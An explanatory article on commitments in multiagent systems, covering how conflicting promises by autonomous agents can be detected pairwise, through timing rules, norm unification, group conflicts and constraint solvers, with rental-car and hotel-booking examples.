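# Detecting conflicting commitments among autonomous AI agents

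## What it means for an agent to be committed

Software agents that act for different people and firms make promises to one another, such as to deliver goods, pay, or keep a machine free. Computer scientists call such a promise a commitment. An agent can make conflicting commitments and be unable to keep them all, and several agents can make commitments that leave them all waiting for each other. The practical question is whether anyone can find these commitments before they cause a failure.

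Suppose fog closes an airport and a nearby hotel has 20 rooms left. Two airlines, Alder and Birch, each have an agent looking for beds for stranded passengers. The hotel's agent offers Alder 20 rooms for the night if Alder pays by 18:00. A few minutes later, in a separate conversation, it makes Birch the same offer. Both airlines pay and stop looking elsewhere. The hotel's staff don't discover the conflict until 22:00, when the second coach arrives, although it had been visible in the agent's outgoing messages since the afternoon.

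Agents like these are now usually LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, calls tools such as a booking system, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. Alder's staff cannot look inside the hotel's agent or reprogram it, so they must plan with only a message promising rooms on payment. Singh explains the need for commitments similarly in *Commitments in multiagent systems*. Wholly independent agents would merely coexist, so useful agents have to depend on others they do not control, and commitments mark the limits of that dependence.

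Researchers in multiagent systems, the field that studies programs interacting with one another, developed the theory from the early 1990s, before the language models existed. Adoption was slow. Research had been under way for more than a decade when Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) wrote, in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, that the theory's take-up "is yet to come".

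### The life of a commitment

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor that it will bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. The hotel's first promise is C(hotel, Alder, Alder has paid by 18:00, Alder has 20 rooms tonight). Alder is the creditor, even though the passengers will sleep in the rooms, and only Alder can release the hotel from the promise.

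The antecedent and consequent are conditions in the world, and it does not matter who brings them about. An insurer can commit to paying a driver's medical bills if the driver is hurt in an accident, without expecting the driver to bring about the antecedent. A commitment also does not imply another in return. If a merchant commits to providing a coffee for $9, the customer is not committed to buying one, and Alder is likewise free to ignore the hotel's offer.

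The offer creates a commitment that is at first conditional. When Alder pays, the commitment becomes active (Telang and colleagues call this "detached"), and the hotel now owes the rooms. The hotel fulfills the commitment when Alder has the rooms. An antecedent with several parts can be met one part at a time. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) gives the example of a pharmacy that will deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver on payment alone.

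The purchase can also go differently:

| Event | What becomes of the hotel's commitment to Alder |
|---|---|
| 18:00 passes and Alder has not paid | It expires, because the antecedent can no longer come true |
| The hotel withdraws before Alder pays | The hotel has cancelled it, without a violation |
| The hotel withdraws after Alder has paid | The hotel has cancelled it and thereby violated it |
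| Alder has paid, and the night passes without rooms | The hotel has violated it |
| Alder writes that it no longer needs the rooms | Alder has released the hotel |
| A sister hotel takes over the promise | The commitment ends and a new one begins, with the sister hotel as debtor |

Accounts differ on who may delegate a commitment. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) lets the old debtor delegate, whereas *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gives that power to the new debtor or to the group in which both operate. The difference matters to Alder because, under the first rule, it may end up with a promise from a hotel it has never dealt with.

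Most of the table depends on timing, and "tonight" is ambiguous. *Resolving Commitments among Autonomous Agents* (Mallya, Yolum and Singh, 2003) attaches a time interval to each condition and distinguishes a condition that must hold at some moment in the interval from one that must hold at every moment. A hotel that provides the rooms for just an hour meets only the first requirement. The paper also gives every commitment its own identifier, so that a debtor who has twice promised to pay $5 cannot satisfy both promises with a single payment. Explicit dates also reveal some defects within a single promise, as in the paper's example of a hotel coupon that expires today but applies only to a stay in the spring.

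### Intentions, goals and locks

Intentions and goals (states of the world that an agent wants to bring about) are private, and an agent can revise them without telling anyone. Debtors often adopt goals that match their commitments, but they need not. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every one of the 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to turn up, and it compensates any it cannot seat. So conflicting promises are not always a mistake, and the hotel may have made them deliberately. Either way, an outsider who wants to know what the hotel owes has to look at its promises.

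A commitment does not protect a resource the way a lock does, by keeping other programs away until the holder gives it up. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, contrast commitments between agents with two-phase commit, a database procedure in which a participant that has voted yes to completing a transaction can no longer back out. Debtors can cancel their commitments, and Venkatraman and Singh regard this as a strength, since a seller whose fish has spoiled needs some way to call off the sale. The drawback is that the promise to Alder does nothing to prevent the promise to Birch. Even a lock in the booking system would help only partly, because it would stop a second reservation but a language model could still write to Birch that the rooms were available.

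### Can a third party check a commitment?

Munindar Singh and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two of the field's founders, disagree about whether commitments consist of what agents communicate or partly of what they think. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) held that important levels of cooperation "necessarily require minds", meaning agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. By Singh's account, Castelfranchi also bases the commitment itself on such mental states. Singh objects that if beliefs and goals were part of the definition, nobody could tell whether a commitment existed without first finding out what the parties had in mind. Yet when a friend promises a lift to the airport and does not appear, an observer can establish that he violated his commitment without knowing whether he forgot or had an emergency.

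Singh's view is the workable one for LLM agents because anyone with access to the message log can see what the model promised, whereas methods for reading its intentions are unreliable.

They also disagree about whether the creditor must accept a commitment before it exists. Castelfranchi says yes, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming someone. Singh replies that the creditor can ignore or release an unwelcome commitment, and that an unanswered offer already commits the debtor. If the debtor wants an answer first, the notation can express that condition, as in C(hotel, Alder, C(Alder, hotel, rooms, payment), rooms), where the hotel will provide rooms if Alder commits to paying for them. This disagreement matters less for checking, because an acceptance is also a message, but it affects when checking can start. Under Singh's rule, the hotel has two commitments as soon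 as it has made both offers. If acceptance is required, there are no commitments to compare until the airlines reply.

Singh's 1999 paper includes the third party in its definition of a commitment. The third party is the group in which the promise arises, such as an online marketplace, and it serves as a court of appeal between debtor and creditor. In this literature, though, a commitment counts as "public" if two agents share it, even if they keep it from everyone else. Alder and Birch can each check the promise made to them, but only the hotel, or someone to whom it shows both conversations, can see that there are two promises.

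### Messages that create and settle commitments

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and traditional protocols list the permitted sequences. In NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods over the Internet, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, the merchant delivers the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt with the decryption key. A merchant who sends a quote before anyone has asked for it breaks the sequence, although no one is worse off.

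Yolum and Singh define each message by what it does to commitments. A quote commits the merchant to sending the goods if the customer promises to pay for them, and to sending the receipt if the customer pays. An acceptance commits the customer to paying if the goods arrive. Defining messages this way allows the order of steps to vary. For example, if the merchant sends the goods unasked, as with trial software, that message creates a conditional commitment to send the receipt on payment. The customer's payment order makes the commitment active, and the receipt fulfils it. A run is complete when no active commitment remains open. If one does, its debtor has failed to do its part.

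Yolum and Singh gave these definitions to a planning program and asked for runs that end with the goods delivered and the customer owing payment. The program found two. One goes from quote to acceptance to delivery, and the other skips the quote. The room purchase is just as flexible. If Alder has committed to paying once it has the rooms, the hotel can hand over the keys first and collect the money in the morning.

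Commitment protocols typically still specify some message ordering, according to *Tosca* (2017), which also treats a quote as a commitment to deliver in exchange for payment. Both sides must also have seen the same messages, which delays can prevent.

Wan and Singh, in *Commitments and Causality for Multiagent Design*, applied the approach to a longer conversation of 21 messages and actions, in which a travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel, the hotel cancels, and the agent finds another. Their algorithm extracted eleven commitments but left the conditions of four undecided because the conversation did not contain enough information to settle them. The terms of a commitment can therefore stay unclear even when every message is already labelled as a request, a confirmation or a cancellation.

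### Norms, and when to check

Agents are also subject to norms, which are rules that oblige, prohibit or permit behaviour for an agent or a role. An obligation requires an agent to bring something about, a prohibition requires it to refrain, and a permission allows it to act. A commitment arises from some communication by the debtor, but a norm can apply to an agent that never promised to follow it. For example, an airport authority might oblige every hotel on its land to keep two rooms free for flight crews. Only 18 of the hotel's 20 rooms would then be available to airlines, even though its agent has sent no message promising to hold any back.

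The boundary between commitments and other norms is not sharp. Singh's 1999 paper treats "ought" as a commitment that an agent owes to its whole group and cannot cancel. Yolum and Singh represent a customer's ban on advertising as a merchant's commitment not to advertise, and they treat permission as a precondition, so a message takes effect only if its sender had permission to send it. Singh's 2025 teaching material, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, lists commitment as one kind of norm alongside authorization, prohibition and power, which is an agent's ability to change what another agent owes. These labels matter little for detecting conflicts, as long as the check covers rules as well as promises.

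A check can take place at design time, before the agents interact, or at run time, while they do. The usual design-time method is model checking, in which a program generates the states that a design can reach and tests whether a specification holds in them. This method requires access to the agents' designs, which vendors may treat as trade secrets, as Venkatraman and Singh point out. Venkatraman and Singh therefore build the model at run time, from the messages that an observer has seen. In their example of a fish auction, the auctioneer asks 50 for a bucket, two bidders decline, the auctioneer asks 40, and one of them says yes. An observer knows from those messages alone that the auctioneer owes the fish and the bidder owes 40.

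Observing a run can prove that a system does not satisfy its protocol, but not that the next run will comply. An engineer could discover at design time that the hotel's booking protocol permits two offers for the same rooms, but nobody can know until run time that 20 rooms are left and that two airlines have each asked for all of them. A run-time compliance test reports a violation only after the hotel has failed to provide the rooms, when the coach has already arrived. Detecting the conflict earlier requires comparing the two commitments while both are still open.

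## When two commitments conflict

Two commitments conflict if fulfilling one requires violating the other. This definition comes from Akın Günay and Pınar Yolum's *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments* (*Proceedings of the 9th International Workshop on Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies*, 2011). Earlier work had mostly followed one commitment at a time through its life cycle.

To compare promises, a program needs facts about their domain, specifically which states cannot hold at the same time. It cannot infer from the phrases "rented to Sally" and "rented to Linus" that one car cannot be rented to both customers at once, so someone has to supply that fact. In Günay and Yolum's notation, one rule covers every car and every pair of customers.

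### Three timing rules

The dates matter too, because Sally can have the car on Monday and Linus on Tuesday. Each promise covers an interval and requires a state either at some moment in the interval or throughout it, a distinction that Mallya, Yolum and Singh had already drawn for single commitments. Suppose a rental agent called Charlie promises a car to Sally for the interval from a to b, and to Linus for the interval from c to d. Günay and Yolum have a rule for each combination:

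| Promise to Sally | Promise to Linus | The promises conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| The car at some moment from a to b | The car at some moment from c to d | a = b = c = d |
| The car at some moment from a to b | The car throughout c to d | c ≤ a and b ≤ d |
| The car throughout a to b | The car throughout c to d | a ≤ c ≤ b or c ≤ a ≤ d |

Two "at some moment" promises conflict only if both intervals consist of the same single moment. Otherwise, Charlie can serve one customer and then the other. If Sally needs the car at some moment in days 1 to 3 and Linus has it throughout days 1 to 5, the promises conflict because his rental covers every day she could have it. If his rental began on day 2, they wouldn't conflict, because she could take the car on day 1. Two "throughout" promises conflict if their intervals share any moment, as days 1 to 5 and days 3 to 7 do.

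Whether two "at some moment" promises conflict depends on how finely the program divides time. Promising the car to both customers for day 6 is a conflict if the program's moments are days, but not if they are hours, because Sally could drive in the morning and Linus in the evening. The rule also ignores the time needed to get from one state to the other. If a driver promises to be at the airport at 10:00 and at a harbour 40 minutes away at 10:10, a program applying the rule would report no conflict because the two moments differ. An engineer could fix this by counting the drive as part of the airport job, which would then occupy the driver from 10:00 to 10:40.

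### One car, two customers

In Günay and Yolum's main example, Charlie has one car, Herbie, to rent out over the next seven days. On day 1 he makes two offers. If Sally pays by day 3, she gets Herbie throughout days 4 to 7. If Linus hands in a promotional ticket by day 5, he gets Herbie throughout days 6 and 7, at a lower price.

| Day | Event | Commitment to Sally | Commitment to Linus | Conflict |
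|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie makes both offers | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| 2 | Sally pays | active | conditional | conditional |
| 3 | Charlie rents Herbie to Sally | active | conditional | conditional |
| 4 | Linus uses his ticket | active | active | definite |

The two rental periods overlap on days 6 and 7, so a program can detect the conflict on day 1, before either customer has done anything. The conflict is then conditional, because at least one of the commitments is still only an offer, and Charlie will have to break a promise only if both customers meet their conditions. If Sally had not paid by day 3, Charlie's commitment to her would have expired, ending the conflict. On day 4 both commitments are active and the conflict becomes definite, so Charlie will violate at least one of them. Günay and Yolum ran the example in a program that tracks commitments as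 events come in. If the program had tracked each commitment separately, it could not have reported a violation before day 6.

Charlie has fewer options as the days pass. Günay and Yolum leave cancellation out of their model, but if Charlie could cancel, he could safely withdraw both offers on day 1, only the offer to Linus once Sally has paid, and neither from day 4. A "definite" conflict also assumes that nothing else changes. Linus could release Charlie from the commitment, or Charlie could borrow a second car if he had promised Linus a car and not specifically Herbie.

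The hotel's two promises likewise conflict conditionally as soon as the offer goes out to Birch, and definitely once both airlines have paid.

A conditional conflict is a false alarm if its two conditions cannot both be met. In *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, Günay and Yolum later added a test for this. Two commitments C(x, y, w, u) and C(x, y′, w′, u′) conflict if the consequents u and u′ contradict each other but the antecedents w and w′ do not. In their example, a conference reviewer must review every paper the chair assigns and must not review a colleague's paper. These commitments conflict because the chair may assign a colleague's paper. They would not conflict if the duty to review covered only assigned papers by non-colleagues.

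The hotel could use the same fix by offering Birch the rooms on condition that Birch pays and Alder has missed its deadline. The later definition leaves out time intervals, so a good checker would combine that definition's test of the antecedents with the timing rules from 2011.

### Obligations and prohibitions

Norms usually apply to whole classes of agents and actions, so a program that compares them must handle variables such as "any client" or "any goods". *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) uses unification, a standard procedure for finding variable values that make two expressions identical. An obligation and a prohibition conflict, under this method, exactly when such values exist. Suppose one norm obliges Kev, a warehouse manager, to tell every client when their goods have arrived, and another forbids every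 warehouse manager from telling Sean, a client, that wire has arrived. These norms conflict because the actions they describe are identical when the manager is Kev, the client is Sean and the goods are wire.

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) extends the method to norms with numerical limits and dates. In its rescue scenario, one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at a grid position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. Another prohibits deploying the same sensor where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The program tests whether the agents, roles and actions unify, whether some position satisfies both sets of limits, and whether the two norms are in force at the same time. Here the actions unify, and both norms cover the rectangle with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40. If the norms are also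 in force at the same time, the program reports a conflict.

The test reports a conflict here even though the agent can comply with both norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues count an obligation as met if the agent has performed one action within the obligation's limits, and a sensor at (20, 10) would do that without entering the forbidden area. The error arises because the test treats the obligation as applying to every position in its range, a simplification that Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. Günay and Yolum avoid the equivalent mistake about time by distinguishing "at some moment" from "throughout".

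A clash between norms is milder when one permits an action and another forbids it, because the agent can comply with both by not acting. Gaertner and colleagues call this an inconsistency and reserve "conflict" for a clash between an obligation and a prohibition. *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2007) uses "conflict" for both. The distinction is useful because only a clash with an obligation can force the agent to violate a norm. The milder clash can still hurt someone who relied on the permission, such as an airline that had counted on a hotel being allowed to sell all its rooms.

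Methods for norms often also include a rule for deciding which norm takes precedence, but these rules do not always suit commitments. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) lets a later prohibition completely override an earlier obligation that falls within its scope. This is sensible when an authority changes its instructions, but it would be a bad rule for promises to different creditors, because the hotel could then escape its commitment to Alder by making a contrary one to Birch.

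### Direct and indirect conflicts

A program can find a direct conflict by comparing the wording of two norms, as when one obliges an agent to do something that the other forbids. Finding an indirect conflict requires knowledge of the domain. Charlie's conflict is indirect because it depends on the fact that a car cannot be with two customers at once.

Vasconcelos and colleagues give a longer example, in which a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers but bad weather has triggered a ban on helicopter flights. The obligation to evacuate does not mention flying, so it does not directly contradict the ban. However, the program has a rule that evacuating people consists of gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting them out. The program uses this rule to replace the obligation to evacuate with an obligation to perform each step, and the obligation to fly conflicts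 directly with the ban. The commander could ask another team to fly instead, but would have to share intelligence with it, which another norm forbids.

Delegation can also cause an indirect conflict. A lieutenant may pass an obligation to a sergeant who is already subject to a prohibition that never applied to the lieutenant. Delegating a commitment carries the same risk, since a sister hotel that takes over the promise to Alder may have already promised its rooms to someone else.

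### Harder cases

The definitions give different results when the two commitments have different debtors. Suppose the hotel also lets a travel agency's agent sell its rooms. The hotel's agent promises all 20 rooms to Alder, and the agency's agent promises all 20 to Birch. Each agent has made only one promise, and could keep it if the other had made none. These promises conflict under Günay and Yolum's 2011 definition, which disregards who the debtors are, but not under their later definition, which requires both commitments to have the same debtor. The 2011 definition is therefore better for anyone overseeing several agents. The later one is enough for an agent checking its own promises, although that agent would miss the conflict in this example.

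The 2011 paper opens with another case involving two debtors. A merchant commits to delivering goods to a customer by the next day, while a delivery company commits to the merchant to deliver them in three to five days. Günay and Yolum conclude that the merchant is going to violate its commitment. Their three rules do not seem to produce this result, because both promises concern the same state, in which the customer has the goods, and a state cannot exclude itself. The merchant might even keep its promise by sending its own van. The problem is that the merchant is relying on a delivery promised for after its own deadline. To detect that, a program would need information about how the merchant plans to deliver.

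Other promises are risky to make together but possible to keep. The hotel might make both offers because airlines rarely take them up. A program would report a conditional conflict, just as it would if both airlines were certain to pay, because the definitions contain no probabilities. For the same reason, a plumber who promises to finish one job by noon and start another at noon has no conflict, even if half of such jobs overrun. Günay and Yolum call a set of commitments feasible if the agents fulfil all of them in at least one possible future, and point out that feasibility does not guarantee fulfilment. An agent that needs a safety margin has to build it into the times it promises.

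Günay and Yolum also distinguish infeasibility from conflict, although the line between them is thin. A professor's role may include attending conferences and giving lectures. They see no conflict in the role itself, but say that the commitments become infeasible if a conference and a lecture fall at the same time. Under their 2011 rules, those two engagements would conflict. The distinction is still useful because the designer of the role does not know the dates, so the problem can only be found later.

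A violation can also be easy to remedy. The professor could miss the lecture and commit to giving another one later. The original commitments still conflict, because the remedy follows the violation rather than preventing it. But if the professor had promised either to give the lecture that day or to make it up within a month, the two commitments would not conflict. Whether commitments conflict can therefore depend on whether the parties included the remedy in the original promise or agreed on it separately.

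van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, make a related distinction. They separate dilemmas, in which an agent cannot meet two obligations together, from contrary-to-duty cases, in which an obligation arises because the agent has violated another. Their calculus also models how these interact. For commercial promises, a checker would do well to report the conflict together with any agreed remedy. An airline that overbooks on purpose, for instance, may want to go ahead. The remedy needs checking too, as the make-up lecture may clash with something else.

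### What the methods have in common

The 2017 survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, classifies 28 papers by when their methods run and what kind of conflict they find. Fifteen present methods that run at design time, and thirteen present methods that run at run time. All the methods can find direct conflicts, and eighteen can also find at least some indirect ones. Every method compares norms only in pairs.

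The methods search for conflicts in different ways. Unification is common, often together with a test of numerical limits. Fenech and colleagues' method for electronic contracts works out which sequences of actions satisfy a contract and looks for points where every remaining option is a violation. NoA, a design for agents that reason about norms, examines the plans an agent could use to meet an obligation and checks their side effects against the agent's prohibitions. An extension of the program Conflict Checker passes norms down through an organization. For example, it takes a permission for a university and derives the same permission for an institute, then for the institute's professors, and then for John, one of those professors. It can then compare that permission with a rule about John.

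Some of the survey's classifications are debatable. Santos and colleagues list Günay and Yolum's later paper only under run time and direct conflicts. Yet one of that paper's examples depends on the domain knowledge that nobody can assign reviewers without seeing who wrote the papers. Günay and Yolum also recommend removing such conflicts at design time.

Domain knowledge is the most demanding requirement of these methods. Santos and colleagues found that every method for indirect conflicts needs a designer to enter the relevant relationships explicitly. In 2011 Günay and Yolum assumed that the facts were already available, and their later paper assumes an ontology, a formal description of the domain's concepts, that all agents share. Vasconcelos and colleagues take their domain rules as given, but concede that preparing them for a realistic setting would require carefully drawing out what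 experts know. One rule can cover all cars and all customers, so the work does not grow with every new promise. But if the designer forgets a rule, the program will miss the conflict without warning.

Someone designing a single conference or rescue operation can reasonably write these rules down, but the hotel, Alder and Birch have separate owners, and none of them is responsible for a shared description of the world. Even with a general rule that two guests cannot occupy the same room, the checker would need the number of rooms left. That number, currently 20, is in the hotel's booking system and changes with every sale.

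## Commitments that conflict only as a group

A program that has all the domain facts it needs can still miss a conflict if it compares commitments only two at a time. Suppose Charlie has one car and promises Sally, Linus and Marcie a full day each with it, on either day 1 or day 2. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three, because they take three days and he has two. A program that applied Günay and Yolum's timing rules to each pair of promises, counting in days, would correctly find no conflict in any pair.

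A group conflict is a set of three or more commitments that the agents cannot all keep, although they could keep any smaller selection of them. Group conflicts arise easily when commitments draw on a limited supply. If a hotel with 20 rooms promises eight each to the airlines Alder, Birch and Cedar, it has enough for any two of them but is four rooms short for all three. Günay and Yolum describe a conference reviewer who receives five papers and has time for three. She can review any two of the papers, so a pairwise check finds no conflict, however many papers she receives.

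### Three promises that contradict each other

A group conflict can also come from the logic of the promises alone. De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Commitment-Based Deals in Boolean Games*, give an example with no shortage in it. A Boolean game is a model in which each agent controls some true-or-false variables and wants certain combinations of values. In the example, agent 1 controls d₁, b₁ and c₁, and makes one promise to each of three other agents:

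| Commitment | What agent 1 owes once the antecedent is true |
|---|---|
| C(1, 2, d₂, d₁ ↔ ¬b₁) | d₁ and b₁ have opposite values |
| C(1, 3, d₃, b₁ ↔ ¬c₁) | b₁ and c₁ have opposite values |
| C(1, 4, d₄, c₁ ↔ ¬d₁) | c₁ and d₁ have opposite values |

A more familiar example is a conference organizer who has to schedule each of three talks for the morning or the afternoon. Three people will each register only if two particular talks are in different halves of the day, and each person names a different pair. The organizer agrees to all three requests.

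Suppose agents 2, 3 and 4 have all met their conditions, and agent 1 makes d₁ true. The promise to agent 2 then requires b₁ to be false, so the promise to agent 3 requires c₁ to be true. The promise to agent 4 then requires d₁ to be false, but agent 1 has made it true. Making d₁ false also fails, because b₁ must then be true, c₁ false, and d₁ true. Since both values of d₁ lead to a contradiction, agent 1 cannot keep all three promises.

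Agent 1 can keep any two of the three promises. Without the promise to agent 4, it can make d₁ and c₁ true and b₁ false. Without the promise to agent 3, it can make d₁ true and b₁ and c₁ false. Without the promise to agent 2, it can make d₁ and b₁ true and c₁ false.

### Testing every subset

De Clercq and colleagues call a set of commitments by one debtor consistent if every non-empty subset C′ passes this test:

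if ante(C′) ∧ δ is satisfiable, then con(C′) ∧ δ is satisfiable

Here ante(C′) means that all the antecedents in the subset hold, con(C′) means that all its consequents hold, and δ stands for the limits on what each agent can do. If the antecedents of some commitments can all hold together, the debtor must be able to bring about all their consequents together. The three promises above fail this condition because their antecedents can all hold together but their consequents cannot.

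Testing only the full set can miss conflicts, because some antecedents exclude each other. Suppose Charlie promises Herbie for day 1 to Sally if she pays, to Linus if he pays, and to Marcie if Sally does not pay. The three antecedents can never all hold, so the full set passes automatically. But Sally and Linus may both pay, so the subset containing their two promises fails. The subset containing the promises to Sally and Marcie correctly passes, because Charlie will never owe both.

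A checker can skip many of the subsets. If Charlie can keep a group of promises, he can also keep any part of it, so the checker needs to test only the largest groups whose antecedents can hold together. In the example with agents 2, 3 and 4, one test of all three promises is enough. But there can be many such groups, and the problem is very hard in the worst case (Π₂ᴾ-complete).

The definition also assumes that each variable is controlled by exactly one agent, and that a consequent contains only variables the debtor controls. Charlie can promise to hand over the keys, but not that the ferry will run. So if a debtor's consequents can all hold together, the debtor can bring them about without help. Without this restriction, a set of commitments could pass even if the debtor needed other agents to cooperate in order to fulfill it.

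The restriction rules out some ordinary promises. For example, a merchant who relies on a delivery company could not promise that the goods will arrive. De Clercq and colleagues also let each agent's limits refer only to its own variables, so an engineer could not state that the hotel's agent and a travel agency's agent are selling the same 20 rooms. The definition therefore works best for an agent checking its own promises about things it controls.

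An agent can avoid inconsistent promises by deriving them all from a single goal. In one of the paper's examples, a nation wants either to disarm together with nation 2 or to stay armed together with nation 3. It might promise nation 2 to disarm if nation 2 does, and promise nation 3 to stay armed if nation 3 does. Those promises conflict if nation 2 disarms and nation 3 stays armed. The nation can instead promise to disarm if both others do and to stay armed if neither does. If only nation 2 disarms, either choice meets the goal, so the nation promises nothing for that case.

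De Clercq and colleagues prove that a consistent set of this kind exists for every goal their logic can express. The method suits an agent that can plan all its promises at once, but Charlie can't do this because he meets his customers one at a time.

### Checking several norms at once

Research on norms was slow to deal with group conflicts, and the pairwise methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed all miss them. In one of these methods, by Oren and colleagues, an agent draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. If the graph has no lines, the norms count as free of conflict. The graph of Charlie's three promises would have no lines, so this method would miss the conflict among them.

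*A Platform for Detection and Resolution of Conflicts among Multiple Norms* (Silvestre, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes MuNoCC, a tool that checks larger sets of norms for conflicts. In its running example, an agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. The agent can comply with any two of these norms but not all three, because wearing a red shirt and matching trousers would mean wearing red trousers, which are banned.

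MuNoCC works in three steps:

1. It sorts the norms into groups that share a context (such as an organization), an agent or role, and an action.
2. It rewrites every norm as a permission. "Must wear a red shirt" becomes "may wear a red shirt", and the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour.
3. Within each group, it looks for a situation in which the agent could use all the permissions at once. It does this for every pair of norms, then every set of three, and so on up to the whole group, and reports a conflict wherever no such situation exists.

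Sorting commitments into groups matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty commitments make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, but 2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 subsets of two or more. A twenty-first commitment adds 20 pairs and roughly doubles the number of subsets. If the 20 commitments fall into four groups of five, however, each group has only 26 such subsets, for a total of 104.

Skipping comparisons between groups is safe only if norms in different groups cannot conflict, which Silvestre and colleagues assume. Suppose Charlie has promised to rent the car Herbie to Sally and Linus for a day each, and has also promised to take it to a garage for a full day's inspection, all within days 1 and 2. Renting out a car and having it inspected are different actions, so MuNoCC would put them in different groups and never compare them. Grouping by car would work better for promises like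 Charlie's. MuNoCC also finds only direct conflicts. It would miss even the conflict among the three rentals, because it does not take into account that one car cannot be with two customers at once.

Silvestre and colleagues tested the tool on 40 norms they had written by hand, and it found 625 conflicts. Of these, 510 were among just 13 norms that specified both an object and an attribute, such as red trousers. Thirteen norms make only 78 pairs, so most of the 510 conflicts must involve three or more norms. This total can count the same problem many times, because if two norms conflict, every larger set that contains both also fails the test.

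One of their strategies resolved all 625 conflicts by deleting five norms and changing the dates on which others applied. Whoever writes a rulebook can make such changes, but Charlie cannot delete his promise to Linus once Linus has paid, so he needs to know which customers to talk to.

### Treating all the commitments as one problem

Günay and Yolum had already avoided going through the subsets in 2013 by turning the question of whether a set of commitments is feasible into a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A program called a solver searches for one assignment of values that satisfies every constraint.

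Charlie's three promises can be written like this:

| Part of the problem | Charlie's case |
|---|---|
| Variables | S, L and M, the days on which Sally, Linus and Marcie have Herbie |
| Domains | {1, 2} for each variable |
| Constraints | S ≠ L, S ≠ M, L ≠ M |

The domains come from the promises, and the constraints come from the fact that Herbie can be with only one customer a day. If the solver tries S = 1, then L must be 2, which leaves no value for M. If it tries S = 2, then L must be 1, which again leaves no value for M. S has no other possible values, so Charlie cannot keep all three promises. The example with d₁, b₁ and c₁ has the same structure, with three variables that must all differ but only two possible values for each.

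If the solver finds an assignment, Charlie has a schedule that keeps every promise, so no pair or larger group of promises conflicts. The hotel example needs only one constraint, that the rooms for Alder, Birch and Cedar total no more than 20.

A single run of the solver covers the case in which all the customers meet their conditions. If some of those conditions exclude each other, Charlie has to run the solver for each of the largest groups of promises that could fall due together. Günay and Yolum also warn that feasibility is hard to compute in practice, because it depends on the agents' resources, their deadlines and what they expect of one another.

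The best time to run such a test is before making the next promise. In *Generating, ranking, and enacting commitment protocols*, Günay (2013) uses it while agents are still negotiating their commitments. This use is called an admission check, and it tests whether an agent can keep a proposed commitment along with those it has already accepted. After making promises to Sally and Linus, Charlie could add Marcie's request, run the solver, find no solution, and offer her day 3.

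An admission check works better if Charlie records each promise as a range of days instead of fixing the day too early. Suppose Sally will take either day 1 or day 2, and Charlie writes her into his calendar for day 1. Linus then asks for Herbie on day 1 only. The calendar shows that day as taken, so Charlie turns Linus away. A solver would have moved Sally to day 2 and accepted both requests.

### Which promises to renegotiate

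If Charlie has already made too many promises, he needs a minimal conflicting set to work out what to change, because a solver's answer that no solution exists doesn't identify which promises conflict. A minimal conflicting set is a set of commitments that he can't keep together, but dropping any one of them would let him keep the rest. Two conflicting promises that he could keep separately form a minimal conflicting set of two, and a group conflict is a minimal conflicting set of three or more.

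Charlie can find such a set by leaving out one promise at a time. Suppose he has also promised Herbie to Nora for day 5 and to Omar for any one day from day 3 to day 6. The solver finds no solution for the five promises. Charlie leaves out Omar's, and there is still no solution, so Omar's promise stays out. The same happens with Nora's. When he leaves out Marcie's, the solver finds a schedule for Sally and Linus, so Marcie's promise is part of the problem and he puts it back. He also has to put back Linus's and Sally's. The promises to Sally, Linus and Marcie remain, and he knows that moving Nora or Omar to another day would not help.

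With 20 commitments, this procedure runs the solver at most 21 times, while checking every subset would take more than a million runs. A single run can still be slow.

Charlie can resolve the conflict by changing any one of the three promises, and he may not have to take the car away from anyone. If Marcie also agrees to accept day 3, the domain of M becomes {1, 2, 3} and the solver finds S = 1, L = 2, M = 3. Santos and colleagues describe a similar renegotiation in NoA, the design for agents that reason about norms. There, the parties to a contract can loosen an obligation until it no longer conflicts with a prohibition. The hotel needs to recover only four rooms, and it could ask one airline for all four or spread the loss over all three airlines.

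An agent's commitments may contain more than one minimal conflicting set. The reviewer with five papers and time for three has five such sets, because any four of the papers are too many. If she returns one paper, she still has four, so she must return another. An agent should therefore run the solver again after each change.

When an agent could resolve a conflict by giving up different promises, it has to choose among them. It can withdraw any promise that is still conditional without violating it. For the others, Günay and Yolum suggest considering which creditor's opinion matters more to the debtor and how much of the scarce resource each promise uses. Breaking one large promise may be better than breaking several small ones. They also suggest that a designer could rank the commitments in advance, for instance by placing a professor's conference talks above lectures.

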